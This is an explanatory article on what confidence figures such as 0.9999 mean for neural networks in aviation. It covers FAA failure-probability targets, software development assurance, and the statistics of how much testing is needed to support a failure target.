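# Certifying safety-critical neural networks at confidence levels such as 0.9999: what the targets mean and how regulators treat them

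## How aviation sets failure targets and where a neural network fits

Aviation authorities approve a new aircraft only after its manufacturer has shown that dangerous failures will be rare, and the more harm a failure could do, the rarer it has to be. For the worst failures on a large airliner, the limit is about one in a billion per hour of flight. Neural networks are programs that learn their behaviour from examples instead of following rules an engineer wrote. Their developers measure how often a network gets the answer right and report a figure such as 0.9999. Companies that want to put networks into aircraft have to relate the two kinds of number. This is hard because the rates may be measured over different units (hours, landings, single images) and because software in aviation is not normally given a failure rate.

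*Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems* (Durand, Dubois and Moss, 2023) describes a runway-detection network that Xwing, a San Francisco company that developed autonomous cargo aircraft, worked on. A camera photographs the ground ahead, and the network marks the four corners of the runway in the picture. Conventional geometry converts the corners into the aircraft's position and orientation relative to the runway, and a tracker follows the corners from one frame to the next. A health monitor rejects results that look wrong, such as a sudden jump in the estimated position. The output supplements the guidance that the aircraft already gets from satellites and from the radio beams of the instrument landing system.

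Durand and colleagues allow the network to miss a runway at most once in 10,000 approaches, a probability of 10⁻⁴, so it has to succeed with probability 0.9999 per approach. They took this limit from a table of hazards that they call notional, so it illustrates a method and is not binding. Whether a regulator could accept it depends on what happens to the aircraft when the network misses.

### Severity classes and their limits

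Safety engineers list what could go wrong with each function of the aircraft and what the consequences would be. They call each consequence a failure condition, meaning an effect on the aircraft and the people aboard that one or more failures cause or contribute to. The severity of the effect determines how often it may occur. The limits for large aeroplanes are in *System Design and Analysis* (2024), an advisory circular from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). Its severity classes and probability terms match those in the European guidance, AMC 25.1309. The circular accompanies a binding regulation, the FAA's *System Safety Assessments* (2024). Manufacturers may propose other ways of complying with the regulation, but in practice everyone quotes the circular's numbers.

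| Severity | Typical effect | Permitted frequency | Limit per flight hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safety effect | Inconvenience to passengers | No requirement | None |
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew, some discomfort | Probable | About 10⁻³ |
| Major | Significant loss of safety margin, possibly injuries | Remote | About 10⁻⁵ |
| Hazardous | Large loss of safety margin, serious or fatal injury to a few people | Extremely remote | About 10⁻⁷ |
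| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually loss of the aeroplane | Extremely improbable | About 10⁻⁹ |

The unit for failure targets is the average probability per flight hour. Engineers normally calculate the chance that a failure condition arises during a flight of average length, then divide it by that length in hours. If the average flight lasts four hours, a condition with a 4 × 10⁻⁹ chance of arising during that flight has an average probability of 10⁻⁹ per flight hour.

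A failure that matters only in the last few minutes of a flight would look harmless if it were averaged over hours of cruise. For such failures, the FAA applies the limit to each flight and converts it to an hourly rate by dividing by one hour, however long the flight lasted. Xwing's 10⁻⁴ per approach therefore becomes 10⁻⁴ per flight hour. Durand and colleagues class a missed runway as major, and the limit for a major condition on a large aeroplane is on the order of 10⁻⁵ per flight hour. The FAA takes "on the order of" to allow up to twice that figure in this class. A detector that succeeds 0.9999 of the time would miss the 10⁻⁵ limit by a factor of ten, unless other equipment made up the difference.

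The same notional table lists an erroneous pitch angle as catastrophic and an erroneous latitude as hazardous. A missed runway is rated less severe, presumably because the aircraft has other guidance and can break off the approach. The table has no row for a network that reports a runway in the wrong place. If the health monitor missed that error, it could be a worse failure than a missed runway, with a target at least 100 times stricter. A single accuracy figure for the network would not distinguish between the two errors.

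The FAA's guidance for small aeroplanes, AC 23.1309-1E, sets looser limits than those for airliners and sorts the aircraft into four classes by engine type, weight and use. The limit for a catastrophic condition is 10⁻⁶ per flight hour for the lightest aircraft with a single piston engine, 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻⁸ for the next two classes, and 10⁻⁹, the same as for airliners, for commuter aircraft. The limit for a major condition is 10⁻⁴ for the lightest class and 10⁻⁵ for the others. Xwing's own cargo airline flew Cessna Caravans, single-engine turboprops heavy enough for the third class, where the limit for a major condition is 10⁻⁵, so the 10⁻⁴ in the notional table would be somewhat loose even for these aircraft.

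### Where one in a billion comes from

The 10⁻⁹ figure goes back to Concorde. According to the FAA, the British Civil Aviation Authority in the 1960s put the probability of a severe accident at about one per million flight hours and roughly estimated that the design of the aircraft's systems caused a tenth of those accidents. It reasoned that a new design should do no worse, so the combined probability of all catastrophic system failures should be no more than 10⁻⁷ per flight hour.

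A manufacturer could hardly work with a limit on the total, because nobody can tell whether an aircraft meets it until someone has analysed every system aboard and added up the results. The authority therefore supposed that an aircraft has no more than a hundred catastrophic failure conditions and gave each an equal share:

10⁻⁶ × 1/10 × 1/100 = 10⁻⁹ per flight hour.

The older European guidance, *AMJ25.1309 Change15*, states that the figure of about a hundred conditions used in the last step is "assumed, arbitrarily". So 10⁻⁹ is an allocated share of a risk budget rather than a measured value, and two of the three factors behind it were rough estimates even at the time. The small-aeroplane guidance uses the same calculation with different inputs (a fatal accident every ten thousand hours, a tenth of these accidents caused by systems, and ten failure conditions) and arrives at 10⁻⁶.

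The FAA states that its values are not accident-rate goals or expectations. It has kept them since the 1970s because aircraft designed to them have had an acceptable service record. It also describes the top class, extremely improbable conditions, as those that nobody expects to occur in the whole operating life of all aeroplanes of the type. As a rough check of the limit against that description, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft that each fly 60,000 hours accumulates 6 × 10⁷ hours, so a condition exactly at the limit would occur 0.06 times on average. If all hundred conditions were exactly at the limit, the fleet would average six such events, so the scheme works only if most conditions stay well below it.

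Meeting the numerical target is also not enough. No single failure may lead to a catastrophic condition, whatever its probability, and the FAA will not accept a calculated probability of 10⁻⁹ if experience indicates that the condition can occur. A design in which one wrong output from one network could crash the aircraft would conflict with the single-failure rule, however reliable the network was.

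### Why software has no failure rate

For aircraft hardware, engineers roughly work out a failure rate for each part and combine the rates. Pumps wear out and solder joints crack, and identical units fail at different times. Dividing the number of failures among a thousand units by their total operating hours gives a rate that is accurate enough for the next thousand. Outsiders tend to assume that software has a failure rate that engineers use in the same way.

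Software does not wear out. Every copy of a program behaves the same way given the same inputs and internal state, and if that behavior is wrong, someone made a mistake in the requirements, the design or the code. The FAA defines an error as a mistake by a developer, a crew member or a mechanic. An error may cause a failure but does not count as one, because a failure is defined as an occurrence that stops a part from functioning as intended.

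The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) says in Issue 02 of its concept paper on machine learning that safety methods differ between branches of aviation, but all of them treat only hardware as subject to random failure, and the reliability of software is "not quantified per se". When engineers calculate the probability of a failure condition that involves a digital function, they usually count only the reliability of its input data and of the computer that runs it. They don't assign a probability to mistakes in the program. Designers guard against those mistakes through the system's architecture, and they check separately for mistakes that could disable several channels at once.

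A programming mistake may be deterministic, but the inputs that trigger it arrive unpredictably, so a given program in a given use does have some chance of failing per hour. The convention is compatible with this, but the chance is hard to determine. The FAA notes that nobody can test everything in a complex system, either because the possible states cannot all be determined or because there would be too many tests. Aviation therefore regulates how people develop the software, on the theory that a sufficiently strict process will find and remove the mistakes that matter.

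This is called development assurance, and it has five levels of strictness. Level A applies to catastrophic failure conditions, B to hazardous ones, C to major ones and D to minor ones, while E covers functions whose failure has no effect on safety. *ML meets aerospace* (Luettig, Akhiat and Daw) describes the industry standards that put the scheme into practice. Safety engineers follow ARP4761A to identify failure conditions and the probability allowed for each. ARP4754B covers the design of the aircraft and its systems, including redundancy, monitors and the assignment of levels. DO-178C covers software, and DO-254 covers complex electronic hardware.

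A higher level requires more evidence. At level D, developers may need to assure only the high-level requirements, which state what the software must do. From level C upward, they must also assure the low-level requirements, from which programmers write the code. They must also show how much of the code their tests exercise, and the required coverage rises with the level. At level C, the tests must run every statement at least once. At level A, they must also show that each condition in a decision can change its outcome by itself.

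DO-178C does not require level A software to fail less than once in 10⁹ hours, although people often write that it does. The mistake is easy to make because charts like the one Durand and colleagues reproduce from the ARP4754 standard list level A and 10⁻⁹ together under "catastrophic", since severity determines both. The probability is a limit on the failure condition, to which hardware failures and outside events also contribute, while the level specifies how to develop the software. Satisfying every level A objective shows that a company followed the strictest process, but it doesn't show that the program meets the 10⁻⁹ limit, and the company may not use that figure as the program's failure rate in a calculation.

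### What a trained network changes

A neural network consists of layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by numerical weights, adds the products and passes the sum through a fixed function, for instance one that replaces negative values with zero. In Xwing's case pixel values go in and runway corners come out. Engineers choose the arrangement of the layers, but they do not choose the weights, of which there may be millions. A training program sets those. It runs the network on pictures in which people have already marked the runway, measures how far off the network's answers are, and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error:

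θ ← θ − η∇L(θ)

Here θ stands for all the weights, L for the average error on a batch of examples, ∇L for the slope of that error with respect to each weight, and η for the step size. Durand and colleagues used batches of four pictures and allowed up to 90,000 steps.

A network can do well on its training pictures without doing well on new ones, so developers divide their data. Xwing trained its network on 23,442 real pictures from 45 flights and 5,000 synthetic ones. Another 4,067 pictures from ten flights formed the validation set, which the engineers used to decide when to stop training. They kept the weights from around step 50,000, where the error on these pictures was lowest. The last 3,488 pictures, from nine flights, formed the test set. Durand and colleagues want a separate certification team to hold the test set and run the tests, so that no developer can tune the network to it.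 They also keep all pictures from one landing in the same set, because successive frames look nearly alike and training on one would make a test on the next too easy.

Test results apply only to conditions like those in the test. Developers therefore define an operational design domain, the range of conditions and inputs for which they design the network and seek approval. For a runway detector, it might cover airports, weather, time of day, distance and angle of approach. Durand and colleagues include the expected proportions of these conditions as well as their limits. The proportions matter because the failure probability is an average over the domain. If the network fails mainly at long range, its failure probability rises with the share of long-range pictures in the domain.

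Their worked example describes the domain by only two quantities, the angle of descent and the distance to the runway, out to four nautical miles. They estimated the network's failure probability at 5.8 × 10⁻³, or about one approach in 170, using a statistical search over simulated approaches that they deliberately stopped early to get an unsatisfactory result. One remedy they suggest is to switch the detector on only within two nautical miles of the runway, which in the example lowers the failure probability to the required 10⁻⁴ without changing the network's weights.

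After training, the weights of such a network stay fixed, and the same picture always produces the same answer, as it would with ordinary software. The code that carries out the multiplications and the computer that runs it can go through DO-178C and DO-254 like any other software and hardware, but the weights do not fit that process.

DO-178C assumes that people write down what the software must do in increasing detail, until a programmer can turn the text into code. Nobody can write such a text for recognising a runway, which is why developers train a network instead. The training pictures contain the detailed requirements "invisibly", as Schweiger, Annighoefer and colleagues put it in *Classification for Avionics Capabilities Enabled by Artificial Intelligence*. A reviewer can notice that a written specification omits wet runways, but can't notice that 23,442 pictures lack some combination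 of glare, slope and worn paint without having already thought of that combination.

Under this process, engineers must also trace every requirement to the lines of code that fulfil it, and every line back to a requirement, so that nothing is missing and nothing is there without a reason. No engineer can say which requirement a given weight in a neural network serves, because training sets the weights together and a weight may matter for some pictures and not for others. Developers can record which data went into each version of the network, as Xwing did, but Luettig and colleagues point out that a gap remains between the requirements and what the system does.

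Coverage measures also lose most of their usefulness for neural networks. In a conventional program, a line that no test reaches may hide unwanted behaviour. A network performs nearly the same arithmetic on every picture, so a few pictures can exercise almost all the code and reveal very little about how the network treats the rest. Researchers have tried counting the units that become active during testing instead of lines of code. According to Luettig and colleagues, studies have found that this does not cover behaviour the way code coverage does, and how to tell when a network has been tested enough remains an open question.

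Durand and colleagues propose treating the network as a black box, much as one qualifies a piece of hardware, and judging it by its measured performance over the operational design domain. This method works for any network, however large. But it relies on testing, and Schweiger and colleagues relay the judgement that, for complex AI, testing alone cannot in practice give confidence equivalent to what DO-178C demands. The proposal looks defensible at one failure in 10,000 approaches, but becomes much harder to defend as the target moves towards 10⁻⁷ or 10⁻⁹.

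It also places the network between software and hardware. Luettig and colleagues give the example of a requirement that a network recognise an object with a probability of 98 percent. A network that passes its tests will still miss two objects in a hundred. These misses recur at a rate that one can estimate, as hardware failures do, and they are not errors in the FAA's sense because nobody has made a mistake. Developers could leave the safety standards as they are and deal with the remaining 2 percent through requirements and development assurance. Or they could give the network a failure probability and include it in the safety calculation alongside those of the pumps and wiring. EASA's concept paper leaves this second option open, in addition to its process requirements. Developers would then need an accepted way to calculate the probability, which Luettig and colleagues considered an unsolved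 research problem.

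## What a figure of 0.9999 can refer to

Engineers can use a network's failure probability in a safety calculation only if they agree on what it is a probability of. Researchers and developers use figures such as 0.9999 for at least six different quantities, several of which they call "confidence". Xwing's runway detector can illustrate all six.

### Six quantities with the same value

Durand and colleagues use 0.9999 in its plainest sense, as the probability of success on one occasion. Safety engineers usually quote the complement, the probability of failure on demand, where a demand is an occasion on which the system has to act. They also have to specify what counts as one occasion, because a network that is right on 0.9999 of pictures can be wrong much more often per approach. At 30 pictures a second, a two-minute approach contains 3,600 pictures, so the network gets about one picture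 wrong every three approaches.

A confidence level describes how reliable a testing method is. Suppose engineers test the detector on a random sample of approaches and use the results to calculate an upper limit for its failure probability. If they repeated the test many times on fresh approaches, the limit would vary, but at a confidence level of 0.9999 no more than about one limit in 10,000 would be below the true failure probability. A high confidence level doesn't mean that the detector is good. For example, engineers could be 99.99% confident that it misses fewer than half of all runways.

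Networks that choose between labels also attach a score to each label. The last step of such a network usually turns its raw outputs z into positive numbers that add up to one:

sᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

A score of 0.9999 looks like a probability, but training does not guarantee that only one in 10,000 answers with that score is wrong. Developers have to check this on data, and a picture unlike anything in the training set can still get a high score. *DEM* (Katz, Levy and colleagues, 2024) proposes a monitor for aircraft networks that flags doubtful outputs for a person to examine, and calls the scores "confidence scores". *Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026), which proposes regulating AI by statistical certificates, uses "confidence" for both the scores and the confidence level of a bound. It also uses δ for both a threshold on the score and the failure probability that a regulator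 would accept.

Other researchers measure how stable an answer is when the input changes slightly. Katz and colleagues define the probabilistic local robustness of a network N at a picture x₀ as

plr(N, x₀) = P[N gives x the same label as x₀],

where x is a random picture in which no pixel differs from x₀ by more than a small amount ε. A value of 0.9999 means that one in 10,000 of these altered pictures gets a different label. The definition compares the network with its own answer for x₀ and not with the truth. A network that mistakes a taxiway for a runway, and goes on doing so however one alters the picture, gets a perfect score.

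Some methods return a set of possible answers instead of a single one, such as a small rectangle that should contain the corner of the runway. The coverage of such prediction sets is the proportion of cases in which the set contains the true answer. Developers can always raise coverage by enlarging the rectangles, but a rectangle as large as the picture is useless for landing, even though it covers every visible corner. *SAVER* (Sivaramakrishnan, Pilipovsky and colleagues, 2024) presents software that calculates something similar, the probability that a network's output falls inside a set the user has marked as safe. This is not coverage in the usual sense, because an output can lie inside the safe set and still be wrong.

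Finally, 0.9999 can express how strongly an assessor believes that a system is safe. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) studies safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use. It compares the assessor to a weather forecaster who predicts a sunny day and whose sunny forecasts have been right 19 times out of 20, or 95% of the time. This 95% describes the reliability of the forecasts rather than the weather, and the forecast may itself state a probability.

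High degrees of belief are hard to justify. Barrett and colleagues needed 99.3% confidence in each of seven independent components, all of which had to be true, to reach 95% confidence in a fragment of a safety case. Reaching 99.99% would allow a doubt of only about 1.4 × 10⁻⁵ in each component. One component of a case for the runway detector would be the judgement that the test pictures resemble those in service, and so small a doubt about that seems hard to defend. EASA also uses "confidence" for a judgement when it says that development assurance reduces the risk from errors "to an adequate level of confidence", but it gives no number.

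The table gives two sentences about the detector for each quantity, one correct and one that confuses it with something else.

| Quantity | Correct | Confused |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of success | "It finds the runway on 99.99% of approaches." | "It finds the runway on 99.99% of approaches, so our test has a confidence level of 99.99%." |
| Confidence level | "At a confidence level of 99.99%, it misses fewer than one runway in 100." | "Our confidence level is 99.99%, so it misses one runway in 10,000." |
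| Network's score | "The label 'runway' got a score of 0.9999 for this picture." | "The score is 0.9999, so the chance that this is no runway is one in 10,000." |
| Share of a perturbation region | "Of all slightly altered versions of this picture, 99.99% keep its label." | "The label survives 99.99% of alterations, so 99.99% of labels are correct." |
| Coverage | "The rectangle contains the true corner in 99.99% of pictures." | "Coverage is 99.99%, so the network's best guess is right in 99.99% of pictures." |
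| Degree of belief | "The assessor gives a probability of 0.9999 that the detector meets its target." | "The assessor is 99.99% sure, so the detector fails once in 10,000 approaches." |

### Two numbers and a population

Engineers who base a claim about a failure probability on tests have to state both an upper limit on that probability and a confidence level. "We are 99% confident that the failure probability is below 10⁻⁴" and "we are 99.99% confident that it is below 10⁻²" are different claims. A developer who advertises only "99.99% confidence" leaves out the limit, which matters more. The detector in Durand and colleagues' worked example has a failure probability of 5.8 × 10⁻³, which is within the 10⁻² limit but 58 times the 10⁻⁴ limit. The 10⁻⁴ claim also requires more testing, about 46,000 approaches without a failure compared with about 920 for the 10⁻² claim.

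Baluta, Chua and colleagues (2020) built PROVERO, a tool that lets the user set both a threshold and a confidence level. It then determines, at that confidence level, whether the share of inputs with a given property, such as a change of label, is below the threshold.

In one example, Sivaramakrishnan and colleagues ask whether the output of a small network falls inside a certain circle with a probability of at least 0.999, and they want the answer at a confidence level of 0.999. One of their methods needs 12,510 random inputs for this. By their formula, raising the required probability to 0.9999 would take ten times as many inputs, but raising the confidence level to 0.9999, which makes a false assurance ten times less likely, would take only about 29% more.

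The claim must also name the population of inputs it covers. Durand and colleagues' remedy of switching the detector on only near the runway narrows this population. The mix of inputs matters as much as their range. In *Assurance 2.0* (2020), which sets out a method for building safety cases, Bloomfield and Rushby explain that random tests can justify a probability of failure on demand if the tests follow the operational profile, the proportions in which situations occur in service. They treat the validity of the statistical model as a separate claim that needs its own support. The confidence level therefore covers only the uncertainty from limited testing, while an assessor's belief in the detector must also account for doubt about the statistical model.

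Even with the right mix, the result is an average, and EASA tells applicants to take this into account. If one approach in a hundred is at night and the detector never fails by day, a failure probability of 10⁻⁴ over all approaches means a failure probability of 10⁻² at night.

A complete claim for the detector might read: "On approaches to these airports, within two nautical miles of the runway and in the mix of weather and light expected in service, the probability that the detector misses the runway is below 10⁻⁴ per approach, with 99% confidence."

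### PROVEN and its "99.99% confidence"

Weng, Chen and colleagues at MIT, IBM Research and Skoltech developed PROVEN in 2018 to calculate how much random noise a picture can take before a network changes its label. In its abstract, *PROVEN* reports an improvement of about 75% over an earlier method "with at least a 99.99% confidence". The 99.99% isn't calculated from a sample, although a statistician would expect a confidence figure to be.

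The calculation starts from one picture x₀ to which the network has given the label c. For some rival label t, the margin is the difference between the network's outputs for the two labels:

g(x) = f_c(x) − f_t(x)

As long as the margin is positive, t cannot replace c. The margin is too complicated to work out directly for every picture in a region, but earlier researchers had found ways to construct a simple linear function that never exceeds it there:

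A·x + d ≤ g(x) for every x within ε of x₀

If the linear function is positive over the whole region, so is the margin, and no change of up to ε per pixel can switch the classification from c to t. This is a worst-case result and involves no probability.

Weng and colleagues then suppose that the changes are random noise, independent from pixel to pixel, symmetric around zero and never larger than ε. The margin is at least as likely to be positive as the linear function below it. Because the linear function is a weighted sum of pixel values, a standard result called Hoeffding's inequality gives a lower limit for that probability:

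P[g(X) > 0] ≥ 1 − exp(−μ² / (2ε²‖A‖²))

Here X is the noisy picture, μ is the value of the linear function at the original picture (which must be positive), and ‖A‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared weights. The program searches for the largest ε at which the right-hand side is still 0.9999.

PROVEN's 99.99% is a lower limit on the probability that one particular picture keeps its label when random noise is added to it. The method calculates this limit without running any tests, so the figure is not a confidence level in the statistical sense. If the noise behaves as assumed, the limit holds with certainty.

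The improvement over the worst-case method comes from assuming that the noise is random. Independent changes to hundreds of pixels largely cancel out in the weighted sum, whereas in the worst case every pixel changes in the most harmful direction. The permitted ε rises from 0.02746 to 0.04912 (78.9%) for a network with two layers of 20 units that classifies handwritten digits, and from 0.00189 to 0.00209 (10.6%) for a seven-layer network that classifies small colour photographs. Each value is an average over ten randomly chosen images.

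Weng and colleagues explain the figure loosely. They write that a 99.99% confidence level means the robustness metric is "almost 100% guaranteed to be certified". Elsewhere they write that at least 99.99% of the computed ε is a certified lower bound, which would make the figure a statement about ε and not about the noise. Their machine-learning conference version a year later (Weng, Chen and colleagues, 2019) uses the term "probability certificates" but keeps the phrase "99.99% confidence". Sivaramakrishnan and colleagues more accurately describe PROVEN's figure as a safety probability.

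The theorem compares the label with one other label at a time. With ten digits, there are nine other labels, so a probability of 0.9999 against each of them guarantees only 0.9991 against all nine together.

The other concerns Gaussian (bell-curve) noise, which has no upper limit. Weng and colleagues restrict its spread so that three standard deviations, or 99.7% of the noise, fall within ε. But that percentage applies to each pixel separately, and a digit image from their data set has 784 pixels. At the largest spread they allow, and with independent pixels, all 784 stay within ε only about one time in eight. The linear function is a valid lower limit only inside that region, so the 99.99% is an approximation for Gaussian noise, not a guarantee. The 78.9% and 10.6% improvements above are for bounded noise, so they do not have this problem.

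To turn PROVEN's result into a failure probability for a runway detector, an engineer would still need to know how often the network mislabels the original pictures, what noise the camera really produces, and how much the result varies between pictures.

### From images and landings to flight hours

Aviation's limits apply per flight hour, so engineers have to convert a figure per image or per landing before they can compare it with them. The formula is simple:

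failures per hour = demands per hour × probability of failure on demand

A success probability of 0.9999 per demand gives very different results depending on how often demands occur.

| Use of the network | Demands per hour | Failures per hour at 10⁻⁴ per demand |
|---|---|---|
| Every image, at 30 images a second | 108,000 | 10.8 |
| One landing every two hours | 0.5 | 5 × 10⁻⁵ |
| One emergency every 100,000 hours | 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻⁹ |

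The formula holds if both factors describe the same operation and every failed demand counts as one failure. The result is always an average number of failures, which approximates the probability of a failure within the hour only when it is far below one.

The 10.8 wrong images an hour is a rate, not a probability. There would be fewer than 10.8 separate failures an hour, because successive images look nearly alike and a network that gets one wrong will often get the next one wrong too. If each run of errors lasted three seconds, or 90 images, there would be one run about every eight hours. The effect of a run on the aircraft depends on the tracker and the health monitor behind the network.

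For the landings, the long-run frequency over all the hours flown is 5 × 10⁻⁵, five times the limit for a major failure condition. The FAA's rule for failures that matter only in one phase of flight gives a higher figure, 10⁻⁴, as it does for Xwing's detector.

The emergency system meets the 10⁻⁹ limit for a catastrophic condition with a network no more reliable than the one in the other two rows. Such a system might land the aircraft if the pilot collapses. Standards for nuclear and industrial plants set targets per demand for equipment that rarely has to act. The 10⁻⁹ result depends on emergencies being as rare as assumed and on the network's failure probability being 10⁻⁴ in the conditions in which they arise. If most emergencies happen in bad weather, a figure from tests in clear weather is of little use. The calculation also leaves out the opposite failure, in which the system takes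 control when nothing is wrong. This can happen at any time while the system is running, so it needs a separate limit per hour.

It is easy to forget the demand rate. Levy and Perl apply their certification scheme to a camera network for automatic emergency braking in cars, and they adopt aviation's limit of 10⁻⁹ per operating hour. To check a network against it, they add up the failure probabilities under several kinds of disturbance, such as glare or a scratched lens:

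P_total ≈ Σ ωᵢ · P(failure | disturbance i) ≤ 10⁻⁹

The weight ωᵢ stands for how often the car meets the disturbance. Constant sensor noise has a weight of 1, so the weights appear to be shares of operating time rather than numbers of images per hour. Each failure probability is the chance that the network misclassifies a randomly altered image, so the total is a probability per image. At 30 images a second, a network that just met the limit would misclassify about 10⁻⁴ images an hour, roughly 100,000 times what the hourly limit allows if every misclassification counts as a failure. Katz and colleagues also cite 10⁻⁹ per operating hour as the reason for measuring the share of altered images that keep their label, but they do not say how many images the network processes in an hour.

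### Whether any regulation requires 0.9999

No regulation seems to set 0.9999 as a threshold for neural networks. In the safety assessment guidance of its concept paper, EASA asks applicants to choose their own performance metrics and work out which thresholds the safety objectives require. A paper for the civil aviation authorities of Asia and the Pacific, EASA (2026), suggests asking applicants how they verified that a model works at "an appropriate level of performance", but gives no number. Outside aviation, Levy and Perl find no numerical definition of acceptable risk in the EU's AI Act, the risk management framework of the US standards institute NIST, or the Council of Europe's convention on AI.

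A project can still arrive at 0.9999. The limit for a major failure condition on the lightest class of small aeroplane is 10⁻⁴ per flight hour. If a network has to act once an hour and nothing else catches its mistakes, it has to succeed with a probability of at least 0.9999 each time. This requirement comes from the severity of the failure and the design of the system, so a different aircraft or a second sensor would change it.

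EASA's rules for AI are also unfinished. In September 2026, its detailed specifications on AI trustworthiness and the third issue of the concept paper were both still proposals. EASA had taken comments on the third issue until 12 August.

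## How much testing it takes to support a target

A short calculation shows that engineers need 46,000 approaches to have 99% confidence that a failure probability is below 10⁻⁴. The same calculation gives billions of hours for aviation's strictest limit, and it relies on assumptions about the tests that are easy to violate.

### Counting tests without a failure

Suppose the detector misses the runway with probability p on every approach, and a miss on one approach makes a miss on another neither more nor less likely. It then gets through n approaches without a miss with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Testers want this probability to be small for any detector that falls short of the target. If they accept a risk α of passing such a detector, which corresponds to a confidence level of 1 − α, they need

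(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ α, so n ≥ ln α / ln(1 − p)

approaches, all of them successful. When p is small, this is almost exactly ln(1/α) / p.

| Failure probability to rule out | Tests at 95% confidence | At 99% | At 99.99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻² | 299 | 459 | 917 |
| 10⁻⁴ | 29,956 | 46,050 | 92,099 |
| 10⁻⁵ | about 300,000 | about 461,000 | about 921,000 |
| 10⁻⁷ | 30 million | 46 million | 92 million |
| 10⁻⁹ | 3.0 billion | 4.6 billion | 9.2 billion |

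Raising the confidence level from 95% to 99.99% only about triples the number of tests required, while each tenfold reduction in the failure probability p multiplies it by ten.

Testing for the 10⁻⁴ target is practical. Ten aircraft that each fly ten approaches a day would complete the test's 29,956 approaches in 300 days. But the test allows no misses, so even detectors that are better than the target often fail it. A detector that misses a runway once in 20,000 approaches, half the target rate, has a 22% chance of passing. One with a tenth of the target miss rate still fails about a quarter of the time.

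Testers can allow for some failures if they plan a longer test. With k failures allowed, the exact binomial rule is

Σ C(n, i) pⁱ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ ≤ α, summed over i from 0 to k,

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i tests out of n. For 10⁻⁴ at 95% confidence, one permitted failure raises the requirement from 29,956 tests to about 47,400, and the detector that is ten times as good as the target now passes 92% of the time. The testers have to choose the plan beforehand. If they start with the shorter test and switch to the longer one only after a miss, a detector exactly at the limit has two ways to pass, and its chance of doing so rises from 5% to 7.6%.

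For a constant failure rate of λ per hour, the chance of T hours without a failure is exp(−λT). Showing with confidence 1 − α that the rate is at most λ therefore takes ln(1/α) / λ hours of testing without a failure. At 10⁻⁹ per hour and 95% confidence, this is about 3 billion hours, or about 340,000 years of continuous flight by one aircraft. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft that each fly 60,000 hours would accumulate only a fiftieth of that.

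### What Hoeffding's inequality costs

Some researchers use more general formulas that require many more tests. Hoeffding's inequality, which PROVEN applies to random noise, also limits how far an observed proportion p̂ is likely to fall below the true value p:

P(p − p̂ ≥ ε) ≤ exp(−2nε²)

Setting the right-hand side equal to α gives n = ln(1/α) / (2ε²). Because ε is squared, a margin ten times smaller requires 100 times as many tests. For a margin of 10⁻⁹ at 99% confidence, the formula gives about 2.3 × 10¹⁸ tests, compared with 4.6 × 10⁹ from the exact rule. A computer that ran the network on a million images a second would take 73,000 years to complete the tests required by the formula and 77 minutes to complete those required by the exact rule.

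The inequality requires such a large sample because it holds for any quantity between zero and one, including one that varies as much as a coin toss. When each failure has a probability of one in a billion, the number of failures in a sample varies far less than that, but the formula gives the same sample size.

Levy and Perl propose using Hoeffding's inequality to calculate in advance the sample size for this target, 10⁻⁹ at a confidence level of 0.99, which they say helps developers plan resources. They do not carry out the calculation. Their method averages robustness scores that can lie anywhere between zero and one, whereas the exact rule applies only to tests with a yes-or-no result. A developer could use the exact rule by making one random alteration to each picture and recording only whether the label changed. The chance of a change is then the same average that Levy and Perl want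 to limit, and 4.6 billion pictures without a change would be enough.

The toolbox by Sivaramakrishnan and colleagues shows a similar gap at a modest target. The example that took 12,510 inputs with one of its methods takes 3,800,452 with the other, which uses a Hoeffding-type formula. The zero-failure rule would need 6,905. The larger sample also provides an estimate of the output's whole distribution, but a safety claim about one limit does not require it.

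### The argument that testing cannot reach one in a billion

Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA's Langley Research Center set out the classic case against measuring such low rates in 1993. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, wrote about conventional programs, but little in their argument depends on how the program came about. It has five steps:

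1. A life-critical system must fail with a probability of no more than about 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁹ in a mission of one to ten hours.
2. Because its inputs arrive at random, a program produces errors at some rate, and engineers have to measure that rate by observing the program.
3. Measuring a rate directly takes a test about as long as the average time between failures.
4. Nobody can test for that long.
5. No statistical model can bridge the gap between a feasible test and the required rate without assumptions that are themselves untestable at that level.

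They conclude that the industry must either relax its requirements or give up trying to show by experiment that systems meet them, and they find neither option appealing.

Butler and Finelli consider a system allowed a 10⁻⁹ probability of failure in a ten-hour mission, which is ten times as strict as 10⁻⁹ per hour. Its average time to failure is 10¹⁰ hours, so testing a single copy until it failed would take more than a million years on average. With ten copies, the first failure would take about 114,000 years, and with 10,000 copies, 114 years. They add that budgets rarely allow more than ten copies because the equipment is so expensive.

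Reliability growth models are one attempt to support such targets with less testing. Engineers record how the failure rate falls as they remove bugs and extrapolate the trend. In an earlier experiment that Butler and Finelli use, a program's failure probability per input fell from 0.98 to 0.0008 over six bugs. At ten inputs a second, the ten-hour requirement allows only 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁵ per input. The fitted trend reaches that level after 23 bugs, but finding the 23rd would take about 340,000 years of testing. Running several separately written programs and comparing their answers does not avoid the problem either, because testers would have to show that the programs almost never fail together.

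Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached the same conclusion in the same year. One of their calculations starts from an assessor who has no opinion about the failure rate λ and treats all values as equally plausible. After t hours without a failure, the chance of another t hours without one is

∫ exp(−2λt) dλ / ∫ exp(−λt) dλ = 1/2,

with both integrals running over all positive λ. A year of perfect operation therefore justifies only an even bet on a second year. Authors of standards have taken the point: according to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the international standard IEC 61508 recommends probabilistic testing, yet recognises that it can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

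The argument does not apply to lower targets. Butler and Finelli call failure rates between 10⁻³ and 10⁻⁷ per hour "moderate reliability", and Xwing's 10⁻⁴ falls in that range. Ashmore (2014) likewise argues in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* that reliability can be quantified in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in all.

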